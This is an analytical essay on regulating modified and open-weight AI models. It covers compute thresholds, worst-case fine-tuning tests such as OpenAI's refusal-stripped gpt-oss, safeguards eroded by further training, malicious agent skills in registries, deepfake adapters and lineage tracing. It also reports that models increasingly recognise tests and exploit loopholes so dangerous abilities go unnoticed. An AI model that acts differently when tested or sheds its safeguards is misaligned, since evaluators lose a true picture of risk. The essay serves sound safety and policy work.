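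Epoch AI's figures support this. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 have nearly equal scores on its capability index, but GPT-5's estimated training compute, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the EU's threshold, while Kimi K2.5's, 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below it. Both are below California's threshold. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but it would have to be more than six times too high for the model to fall below the EU's threshold.

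Supporters of thresholds can reply that a filter needs updating and that the EU's law allows for this. The Commission can change the threshold, add other indicators and designate individual models. Lowering the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ would cover Kimi K2.5. But about 20 models had already crossed 10²⁵ by the end of 2024, and each reduction would cover more models and make the filter less selective. No reduction would cover a skill or a merge by itself, since these add almost nothing to total compute.

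So a compute threshold remains reasonable for deciding which base models to examine first. The evidence is much weaker for using a proportion of the original training compute to decide whether a modified model needs examining again. The Commission reasons that a modification using a third of the original compute should produce a significant change. That is plausible, but the results on skills, reinforcement learning and inference all suggest that a smaller amount often will too.

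### Regulating firms instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed making the company, rather than the model, the main unit of regulation. Their rules would apply to companies based on overall scale, measured for example by annual spending on AI research and development, and would cover how those companies manage risk in general. The rules would apply whether an improvement came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a better harness. A company couldn't avoid them by splitting its work into several models that each fell below a threshold, and they could also cover models that it uses only internally.

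California and New York already do this in part, by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But the revenue test applies only to developers that have a model above the compute threshold, so it narrows that group without adding any developers below the threshold.

How well the Carnegie approach would work depends on where capability comes from. If a few firms absorb the best additions into their own products, as the integration forecast predicts, regulating those firms covers most of the capability that matters. If a few firms supply the underlying models and many others customise them, the approach covers the suppliers but not the customisers. If small groups can assemble highly capable systems from public parts, a spending test will miss them because it is designed to exempt small spenders. Ball and Ramakrishnan can reply that the largest developers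 are likely to reach dangerous capabilities first, and current evidence supports that. But open-weight models trail those developers' models by only about four to seven months on most measures, and much smaller organisations can then modify models of similar capability. Other kinds of duty could apply to those organisations regardless of their spending or compute.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity as the measure, as Pachocki's record of OpenAI's models does. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction.

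Testing how well a model predicts has an advantage for modified models, because it measures the result of training rather than the amount. Anyone who holds the weights can run the test without knowing who trained the model, on what data, or in how many stages. Successive developers couldn't hide an improvement in prediction by dividing the training among themselves, and a distilled model would be held to the same standard however little compute its training used.

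Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The first objection is particularly serious when capability comes from later additions. Reinforcement learning helped make o3 far more capable than GPT-4o at about the same perplexity, and skills and tool connections don't affect perplexity. Fine-tuning a model for one job can make it better at that job but worse at predicting general text.

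A limit on perplexity could therefore slow the growth of base models while leaving developers and modifiers free to build on them in other ways. Perplexity reflects some improvements that a compute count misses, such as better data and more efficient training. But neither measures how much skills help an agent, which can only be measured by testing the model together with its skills.

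## Safety testing before the final system exists

A developer testing a model before release doesn't know which skills, adapters and tools people will later use with it. Testers therefore measure what the model can do now and forecast what it might do with those additions.

### The allowance for later additions

Suppose testers have a measure of some dangerous ability, and have settled on a score T above which a developer shouldn't release the weights. If the model scores c, the result holds for later versions only when

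c + a < T

where a is the largest improvement that others could plausibly make. With T at 60 and c at 45, there are 15 points to spare. An adapter worth 10 points wouldn't use them up, and neither would a set of tools worth 10. Someone who used both might reach 65, or somewhat less if both fix the same mistakes.

In the OpenAI study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers of recent open-weight models reported how often the models refuse unsafe requests. Those figures describe only the version that the developer released.

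The right allowance depends on who modifies the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. It also notes that ordinary users can download what a stronger group has made. So even if the worry is about ordinary users, the allowance has to reflect the most capable group willing to publish its work.

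The allowance for capability gains also has to cover additions that nobody has made yet. A model's weights stay the same after release, but tools, skills and coordinating programs keep improving, so an allowance that was generous may be too small within a year.

### Why nobody can test every combination

If a hub holds 1,000 adapters for one model, roughly the number Liu and colleagues collected for Llama, there are about 166 million ways to choose three of them. Testing each combination for one minute would take a single machine 316 years. The count excludes differences in how strongly each adapter is applied, and all tools and skills. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that hostile fine-tuning alone can vary in its data, length and settings, and they call exhaustive testing "computationally prohibitive".

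The number of possible combinations overstates the problem if most of them barely differ from the base model. Liu and colleagues' results suggest this, since only adapters for closely related tasks clearly helped. Testers could then focus on combinations of adapters on the same subject. If 20 of the 1,000 adapters concern biology, there are 1,140 ways to choose three of them. However, Liu and colleagues measured useful skills, not dangerous ones, and choosing by subject depends on descriptions, which a third of the models on Hugging Face lack.

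Testing a random sample of combinations gives limited assurance. If 3,000 randomly chosen combinations all pass, testers can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is dangerous. Up to 166,000 dangerous combinations could still remain, and someone looking for one won't choose at random. Testers do better when they imitate that person and look for the most dangerous combination they can make.

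### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI took this approach in 2025 before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled adversary with millions of dollars to spend on computing, who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. They made private versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests and had extra training in biology or hacking.

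The biology tests covered practical laboratory knowledge, mistakes in written protocols, troubleshooting, and long answers about biological threats. Four more biology tests came from SecureBio, a non-profit. The hacking tests used five simulated networks and puzzles from security competitions. Wallace and colleagues compared results mainly with o3, a leading closed model from OpenAI, and for biology also with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The score below for professional-level puzzles comes from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

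| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Clearly better on one, level or slightly better on the rest |
| SecureBio's four biology tests | About level on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | 3 points lower | No comparison |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both at zero | No comparison |

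OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company had already judged o3 to be below that level. It concluded that the modified gpt-oss was also below it, and that the release would add little to what other open models offered. If anything, the comparison overstated what gpt-oss added, because the other models didn't get the same extra training.

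Extra training raised biology scores substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and used a web browser, but it hardly changed hacking scores. Testers therefore need to allow for the effect of extra training separately for each danger.

METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release, and its one lasting complaint was that OpenAI hasn't published the score a model would need to count as High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't share them. METR also noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, which made the fourth, on finding mistakes in protocols, especially important to the verdict. In terms of the formula, OpenAI made a serious attempt to estimate c + a but didn't disclose T, the threshold.

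The review was narrow by design. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review. Reviewers could propose only changes that OpenAI could make in 14 business days. By OpenAI's count, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. OpenAI declined a recommendation to use stronger scaffolding on every test because it expected little further gain.

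For modular systems, the biggest gap in the testing may be scaffolding. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple tools, and that software that delegates work to subagents might have raised the scores. The exercise also considered only one modifier. OpenAI's scenario didn't cover METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and releases the result for others to develop further. A chain of modifiers can escape the EU's compute rule in much the same way.

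### Comparable tests in 2026

Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes similar tests of the company's Inkling and Inkling-Small models. The company fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and found that these versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models did. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release.

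The company gives no scores, so readers can't tell how far the model was from a dangerous level. It describes removing refusals but not extra training in dangerous subjects, which suggests a milder test than OpenAI's. Inkling was also an easier case because it isn't among the most capable models. Thinking Machines mentions Anthropic's report in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. Open models trail by roughly four to seven months in hacking ability, so they could reach that level around the end of 2026, and a developer that tests one then may get much more worrying results.

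Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the company, report that it let vetted security partners try the model before it widened access. The company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging lets a developer watch how people use a model while access can still be withdrawn.

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both defended their releases partly by comparing them with open models that people could already download. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, because withholding a model that adds no risk would not make anyone safer, but it does not limit the total increase over many releases. If each new model may be 3% more capable than the best so far, ten releases allow a 34% increase. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well. *International AI Safety Report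 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, also warns that small increases in risk can add up.

Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall open weights and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. They also find that testing before release has become less reliable for AI models generally. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, or exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. If so, c may be too low even before anyone adds anything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case tests that include malicious fine-tuning, but says it is unclear how to do them rigorously.

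### Ordinary changes can weaken safeguards

A modification can also unintentionally remove something, such as a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave a model extra training to disrupt its handling of text about biological threats. When they then fine-tuned it on unrelated Wikipedia articles, this safeguard soon stopped working. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own contracts could disable a safeguard in the same way and never find out, because it would probably test only how well the model handles contracts.

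One explanation, from earlier research that O'Brien and colleagues quote, is that fine-tuning usually adds a thin layer of behaviour and leaves the underlying abilities intact. A little more training can then disrupt the added behaviour.

Casper and colleagues include merging and quantization among the changes that can impair safety, but they give no figures. Merging models by plain averaging dilutes safety training like any other change. If only one of four parent models has had safety training, the merged model keeps a quarter of that training's effect on the weights. Research that Wallace and colleagues cite shows that people can misuse several models in combination even when each is safe by itself.

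This weakens the case for testing only the adapters that deal with dangerous subjects. An adapter for recipes won't teach a model virology, but it might make the model more likely to discuss it.

### Abilities that only a group has

The patchwork AGI hypothesis requires that a group of agents can do what none of its members can. In *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, Puelma Touzel (2026) explains mathematically how this could happen. Agents meet in pairs, and each chooses whether to go or defer, like drivers at a narrow bridge. If both go, each loses 1 point. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. Agents that go at random half the time average 2.5 points, while agents that reliably take opposite roles average 4.

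To take opposite roles, they need a way to tell whose turn it is. In the model, each agent has a visible record of its past behaviour, and the difference between two agents' records serves as the signal. Stable roles form once a quantity called the loop gain exceeds 1. For a single type of encounter it is

Λ = (2β/γ) × η × ((1 − ρ)/σ) × u

Here β is how strongly actions shape the records, and γ is how fast the records fade. The agent's skill at reading signals is η, and the noise in those signals is σ. How the platform pairs agents determines ρ, the correlation between partners' records. The strength of the convention that connects records with roles is u.

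Suppose Λ is 0.6 and the platform's operator halves the noise. Λ rises to 1.2, and the group starts to divide up its work. Each agent is as skilled as before, so testing it alone should give the same result. A developer who had tested every agent separately would have no warning that the group's behavior would change.

Puelma Touzel also proposes a warning system based on how agents' records vary together before roles form. This pattern should indicate whether roles will appear one at a time or in a sudden rush. The proposal rests on the mathematics of a very simple game and may not carry over to language models doing complicated work. But Kim and colleagues' comparison of teams with single agents showed that coordination can change results without any change to the models.

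### Larger margins and repeated tests

The simplest remedy is to require a larger safety margin. Tse and colleagues recommend that an open-weight model count as dangerous at a lower measured ability than a closed one. They would also let the threshold depend on how well society can cope, for example on whether companies that make custom DNA screen their orders. The same model could then be acceptable one year and not another.

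They don't put a number on the difference, and any single number would be hard to defend because gains vary so much. On SkillsBench, for example, skills added between 4 and 26 points. A margin large enough to cover the top of such a range would stop many harmless releases, while an average margin would be too small for the largest gains, which matter most. The gpt-oss study suggests a better method, which is to measure how far determined modifiers can get with the particular model and add a margin for what they missed.

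Margins also need rechecking as systems change. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest after any material change in training data, later training, architecture, tools and agent abilities, or release method. This suits modular systems better than legal triggers based on compute, because adding a tool can prompt a retest. They suggest retesting only the affected components, which saves work but could miss interactions between components. For example, a new search tool might pass its own tests and still find documents that make the model dangerous.

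A bigger limitation is that developers can't see what others do with downloaded weights. Someone would also have to retest the derivatives. Users post about 170 Qwen derivatives a day, so if testing each one took one machine a full day, that family alone would keep about 170 machines constantly busy. Casper and colleagues consider affordable testing of thousands of models an unsolved problem.

### Testing the assembled system

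Whoever assembles a product can test it with its actual tools, instructions and permissions. If the set of parts is fixed, the tester can measure c + a directly instead of estimating a, which removes much of the guesswork. This works best for closed systems, whose providers control how they run. The UK AI Security Institute notes that for open weights, auditors can't use input and output tests to assess what modifications could do, so they need full access to the model.

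Even a thorough test of an assembled system covers only that configuration. An agent with 20 optional skills could load any of 2²⁰ sets, or about a million, and an agent that searches a public marketplace has no fixed list of skills. The assembler could limit the agent to combinations already tested, but the agent would lose much of the flexibility that made skills attractive. The assembler may also lack the expertise to test for risks such as help with biological weapons.

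Hosted fine-tuning is a compromise in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers train versions there. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, argues that this preserves most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider monitor use and withdraw access. Hosting also gives the developer examples of real modifications to test before deciding whether to publish the weights. But people planning serious misuse could wait until the weights are published, so the developer couldn't learn much about them from a trial period without incidents.

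### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Tests would have less to catch if the model had never learned dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A filter searched each document for terms associated with biological threats. The strictest version discarded every document with at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training data. A more selective version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the term search had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

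The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia, which had undone the other safeguard, didn't restore the missing knowledge. This makes filtering unusually well suited to open-weight models, because the protection lasts through many changes that a developer can't foresee.

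Filtering doesn't protect against information from outside the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract beside each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts how the model handles such text helped, but no defence they tested withstood both further training and supplied information. Filtering is therefore strongest against adapters and weakest against search tools and document collections. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone with a good search tool could read the documents without a model's help. That is less reassuring if the model understands the documents much better than the person does.

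The evidence has other limits. The models were small by current standards, and the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions about background knowledge, which is very different from the ability to cause harm. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, so the researchers excluded questions that models could answer from the choices alone. The retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, far less than the computing power available to the adversary OpenAI imagined.

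OpenAI had less success with a milder measure. It filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology-related datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable model whose biology data OpenAI hadn't halved. Half of a large body of text may be enough to learn from, so this result needn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering can work when it covers a whole field of science, but does less for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity. Hacking may be the hardest case, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, and a model that had never read about software vulnerabilities would be little use for fixing them.

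## Duties for modifiers and hosting sites, and tracing a model's origins

A developer can test a model and filter its training data only before other people start changing it. Lawmakers could also place duties on people who modify models, or on the sites that distribute the modified versions. Some of these duties depend on knowing which model came from which, and the modifier may not have recorded this honestly, or at all.

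### Four ways to reach a modifier

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, compare the options for the EU and the UK. They count anyone who changes another developer's model, by fine-tuning it or building software around it, as a downstream developer.

Rules could apply directly to modifiers, who might have to register, update the model's documentation, test the new version, repair damaged safeguards or report incidents. A regulator could then act against the person who made a dangerous change. But some modifiers are badly placed to judge the risk, such as customers who fine-tune a model on its developer's servers and never see the weights.

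**Duties on the original developer.** The developer might have to test likely modifications, leave a safety margin, vet customers, monitor what they fine-tune on and cut off those who break the rules. Many large developers already do some of this, and few firms would need regulating. But nobody can vet, monitor or cut off people who have already downloaded the weights. Developers might also forbid nearly all modification out of caution, or avoid the restrictions by setting up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the parent company isn't allowed to do.

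**Liability.** Tort law lets injured people sue those who failed to take reasonable care. It can cover dangers that no lawmaker foresaw, but it applies only after someone has been harmed. The victim must prove that a developer's carelessness caused the harm, usually without knowing how the model works. It is also hard to identify an anonymous uploader, or to collect damages from one who has no money.

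**Voluntary guidance** needs no new law, and courts may later use it to decide what counts as reasonable care, but people who intend harm will ignore it.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and requiring original developers to consider modifications in their risk assessments. They would impose direct duties only on a small group of modifiers, and only if monitoring shows that modified models cause enough harm to justify them. In 2025 they found verifiable examples of such harm "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a particular modification was responsible.

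A company that fits new winglets to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate, which covers the part's effect on the whole aircraft. Food businesses in the EU must be able to name the supplier and the buyer of every product. These systems work because identifiable businesses handle physical goods. But anyone can copy an AI model at almost no cost, and many people who upload one don't give their real names.

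### What should trigger a duty

Direct rules need a way to pick out the few modifications that matter. Williams and colleagues want a trigger that tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to evade and doesn't apply to too many people, but none of their candidates meets all four criteria.

| Trigger | In its favour | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The modifier's revenue or staff | Easy to check, and spares small firms | Says little about risk |
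| Compute or money spent on the change | Fairly easy to measure | Misses cheap removal of safeguards, and people can stop just below the line |
| Fine-tuning on dangerous subjects | Targets some of the riskiest changes | Hard to separate weapons data from ordinary biology |
| Altered safeguards | A good sign of some risks | Doesn't show how large the change was |
| A gain in ability | Probably tracks some risks well | Nobody knows until the modified model exists and someone tests it |

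They therefore suggest a combination. A modifier would have duties only if the original model was regulated and the modifier either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had another reason to think the risk had become unacceptable. Those modifiers would have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had dealt with it.

Heavy use of compute could be one of those other reasons. Williams and colleagues suggest starting at perhaps 10% of the threshold for original developers, which would be 10²⁴ operations in the EU. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Unlike the EU's one-third rule, the combination would also cover someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards by training it a tiny amount.

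The combination has two gaps. A firm has no duties if it weakens a safeguard by accident and has no reason to suspect that it did. This is fair to the firm, but the weakened model still circulates. The combination also exempts anyone who starts from an unregulated model, even though Williams and colleagues accept that a modifier could make a weaker model dangerous. If a law covered only models above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, someone modifying Kimi K2.5 would be exempt whatever they did to it, unless the modified model itself came under the law.

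### What small developers would pay

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it is hardest for small firms to afford. If a safety assessment cost $50,000, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a firm that earns $50 million a year and 10% at one that earns $500,000. Williams and colleagues expect some small developers to leave the market or never enter it. Others might ignore the rules because they can't afford to comply or think the regulator is unlikely to notice them.

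If thousands of modifiers each had to produce a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, there might also be too few qualified people to write or check them all. To reduce the work, Williams and colleagues propose that modifiers show only that the changed model still fits the original developer's safety case, and add to the existing documentation instead of starting again. This works only if the original developer shares enough information.

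Heavy duties could also make it expensive to modify a model, which would lead more customers to buy complete systems from large developers. The integration forecast would then come true partly because of the rules.

### The American argument over open weights

In the summer of 2026, the US debated whether people should have certain open models at all, mainly Chinese ones, on which many American derivatives depend. In June, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). By July, the administration was reportedly considering an executive order to restrict Americans' access to Chinese open models (CyberScoop).

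Technology companies objected in Microsoft's open letter of July 24, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Hugging Face, but not Anthropic.

The letter argues that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. Customers can control their data and avoid depending on one supplier. On safety, it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect. Closed models can also fail or be hacked, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

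These are good arguments against a ban. The defence argument is strongest for hacking, where a defender who finds a flaw can repair it. It is weaker for biological weapons, because nobody can patch human bodies in the same way, and defence does little to help a person whose face appears in a fake sexual image. The letter concedes that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse", but its arguments against a ban don't settle whether modifiers should have to label their work or hosts should have to check it.

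The signatories also have money at stake. Shepard (2026) points out in Fortune that wider use of open models could increase sales for chipmakers such as NVIDIA. This financial interest is a reason to check the signatories' claims, but it doesn't justify dismissing them.

On August 4, the White House showed companies a plan for voluntary government testing before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models would be exempt. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the plan covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though open models might face review later if their abilities jump. For now, the plan doesn't cover the models that outsiders can modify most freely.

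The White House was still considering a ban on Chinese open models in late August, according to *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body* (Hess, 2026). Mozilla, a signatory of the letter, wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". No broad ban was in force by mid-October, but Congress was considering narrower restrictions, described in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A House bill would stop federal agencies from buying software built on Chinese models. Section 1651 of the Senate's proposed defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from listed Chinese companies, or "derivative models" made from them by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging.

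Such a rule could reach many American products, but it depends on someone being able to trace a model's ancestry. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open models were already in wide use across the American economy but much of this use was hard to track. The committee grouped some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running".

### Civitai and models of real people

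Intervening at hosting sites is attractive because a few sites distribute the work of a huge number of modifiers, and a site can remove a file without finding out who made it. Williams and colleagues left hosts for later research, but the effects of a host changing its rules can be seen at Civitai, the hub for image models.

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), the Oxford researchers Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models, hosted mainly on Civitai, for making images of identifiable people. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the subjects of 96% of the models, and the subjects ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the models appeared to be intended for making sexual images without the person's consent, which the hosts' terms prohibited.

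Most were LoRA adapters. Making one could take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The training would fall below any compute threshold, and testing the base model wouldn't reveal whose face someone would add later.

Payment companies had more effect. Civitai tightened its content rules in April 2025 under pressure from them, but its card processor still stopped handling its payments in May. Later that month, Civitai banned models of real people altogether. It also cited new laws in the US and Europe, so the payment companies may not have been the only cause. But they could threaten the whole site's income, whereas a victim usually had to ask for the removal of one model at a time.

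Some of the models soon reappeared. In July 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that users had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. That is about one in seven of the Oxford total, if the two counts are comparable. Others may have moved to private groups or to sites that nobody searched, and copies that people had already downloaded still worked.

The ban probably made such models harder for casual users to find, which matters when the harm comes from many people doing something easy. These figures count files and downloads, not the images people made, so they don't show how much the abuse fell. A host can automatically recognise an exact copy of a banned file, but even a small change to the file defeats simple matching. Hosts that want to keep banned models from returning therefore need to share information and compare the files' contents.

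### Security in skill registries

Agent skills raise a different problem for hosts, because a skill can harm the person who installs it. The agent may run the skill's code with access to the user's files and accounts.

Two security firms reviewed public registries in February 2026. Koi Security checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and judged 341 (12%) malicious. Nearly all of those came from a single campaign. Snyk checked 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another registry, skills.sh. It found serious security flaws in 13.4% and flaws of some kind in 36.8%, but its reviewers confirmed only 76 skills (2%) as malicious. Flaws may result from carelessness, which explains part of the difference between Snyk's figures. The gap between the two firms' counts of malicious skills shows how much one large campaign, or the date of the review, can affect the result.

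OpenClaw's maintainers responded by sending skills to VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. ClawHub now blocks skills that the scan flags as malicious, puts warnings on suspicious ones and rescans the rest every day. Users can report skills, and publishers need a GitHub account at least a week old, though that would do little to stop someone determined. The maintainers acknowledged that scanning wouldn't catch everything.

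There are so many skills that even a good scanner would make thousands of errors. If 2% of two million skills are malicious, a scanner that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would miss 4,000 malicious skills and flag 19,600 harmless ones. Human reviewers would still have many skills to check. Skills are easier to review than adapters, though, because a skill consists mostly of readable text and code, while an adapter is a file of numbers.

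### Working out ancestry from the weights

Most models on Hugging Face have no listed parent, but researchers can often identify one by comparing weights, because fine-tuning leaves most of the parent's structure in place. Similarity alone doesn't show which model came first, though, because comparing A to B gives the same result as comparing B to A.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, solve this with a third model from the same family, the witness. Treat each model's weights as a point in space. To score model A against model B with witness W, take the direction from A to B and the direction from A to W, and calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

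overlap(A; B, W) = (B − A) · (W − A) / (‖B − A‖ × ‖W − A‖)

Suppose a parent model with only two weights sits at (0, 0), and two people fine-tune it separately, producing children at (3, 0) and (0, 4). The directions from the parent to the two children are at a right angle, so their overlap is 0. The directions from the first child to the parent and to the other child are roughly similar, with an overlap of 9 / (3 × 5) = 0.6. The test therefore picks the model with the lower overlap as the parent.

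Real models behave much the same way. Across 176 language models in 16 families, the average overlap was 0.02 measured from a parent and 0.55 measured from a child. The method identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions with one witness and in 99.4% when it averaged all available witnesses. A variant that compares only the main directions of change found the original base model in all 16 families. The whole test took about eight hours on one graphics processor.

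The answers used for scoring came from what uploaders had declared on Hugging Face, so errors in those labels would affect the score. The method also works poorly when a child has barely changed. By Li and colleagues' formula, the test fails if the child moved only a hundredth as far from the parent as the witness did and the cosine between their changes exceeds 0.005. The method is less reliable at distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%.

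The method also doesn't identify the models that went into a merge, though with one witness it put the merge on the descendant side of its family's base model 96 to 97% of the time. In the two-weight example, averaging the children gives (1.5, 2), but so does averaging models at (2, 1) and (1, 3), so no one can tell from the merged weights alone which pair was used.

Witness Overlap also needs a list of models with matching shapes that are already known to belong to one family. Li and colleagues point to an existing test that can produce such a list by comparing models' outputs. On the same models, it found 91% of true relatives, with one false match among 2,400 unrelated pairs. Li and colleagues didn't test models altered to hide their origin or merges across families.

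### Comparing models of different shapes

A modifier may remove layers, combine parts of several models or change the tokenizer, the component that splits text into the fragments a model reads. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) compares models even after such changes. Two models may have different numbers of units, but their vocabularies mostly overlap, so Spanner describes each layer by how it relates the shared fragments to one another. It then measures the angle between the two models' sets of layers, which ranges from 0 for models with the same layers to about 1.57 radians (a right angle) for unrelated ones.

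The typical distance was 0.14 between a fine-tune and its base, and 0.15 between a merge and each of its parents. Spanner missed only one of 83 documented parent-child pairs. The child in that pair was a small Llama model that its developer had cut down from a larger one and then trained further by distillation.

Ritch also audited 101 parents that uploaders had declared on Hugging Face. Two models appeared unrelated to their declared parents, and several others were closer to a different member of the parent's family. For example, uploaders listed the chat version of a Qwen model as the parent of eight training runs that were far closer to the base version. Ritch doesn't claim that these labels are definitely wrong, but auditors can use the discrepancies to decide which models to investigate.

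The method is cheap enough for a hub to use. Comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion weights each takes about 17 hours and costs about $30 in computing. Downloading the models takes extra time, because they total 16 terabytes at 16 bits per weight.

Spanner doesn't show which model came first, so an auditor might use it to find a family and Witness Overlap to order its members. Neither can detect from weights that a model was distilled. The distance between a distilled model and its teacher was 1.568, the same as for unrelated models. Section 1651 would cover distilled models, so enforcing it for them would require other evidence, such as similar outputs or records of who queried the teacher. Similar outputs are weaker proof, because independently trained models from the same company also tend to resemble each other.

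Ritch didn't test Spanner against anyone trying to defeat it, and most of the models in the tests were small. Extensive further pretraining also hides a model's ancestry. Models that had gone through it had a typical distance of 1.44, close to the value for unrelated models.

### Records that people declare

Besides model cards, which are only as accurate as their authors make them, two more formal kinds of record come from software security.

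A digital signature shows who published a file and whether it has changed since. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in 2025. The publisher's software calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the result with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one weight has changed. A signature can prove that a download is exactly what Alibaba released, but not that the model is safe. It also can't distinguish a harmless conversion from a dangerous fine-tune, since both break the original signature.

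A parts list, or bill of materials, records what went into a product. The software standards CycloneDX and SPDX both have formats for AI, which can list base models, datasets and code. For an assembled system, this is the most useful of the declared records because it can list all the parents of a merge, the teacher of a distilled model and the skills an agent uses. It may be impossible to identify any of these from the weights. If someone finds a malicious skill, a company with accurate lists can quickly see which of its products contain it.

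But a parts list is reliable only if the person who writes it is honest. A signature helps hold that person accountable for the contents but doesn't guarantee that they are true. Government buyers can demand such lists because suppliers want the contract, but an anonymous hobbyist has much less reason to keep one.

### What works without the modifier's cooperation

| Measure | Does it work if the modifier won't help? | Main limit |
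|---|---|---|
| Guidance, registration, model cards and parts lists | No | Careless and malicious modifiers may ignore them |
| Liability | In principle | Someone must find the modifier and prove the cause of the harm |
| Testing and safety margins by the original developer | Yes | Nobody can foresee every change |
| Monitoring of hosted fine-tuning | Yes | Ends once people can download the weights |
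| Scanning and removal by a host | Yes | Covers only that site |
| The original developer's signature | Yes, for detecting that a file has changed | Doesn't show what changed or who changed it |
| Comparing weights | Yes, if the auditor can get the weights | Can't see skills or distillation, and may fail against deliberate disguise |

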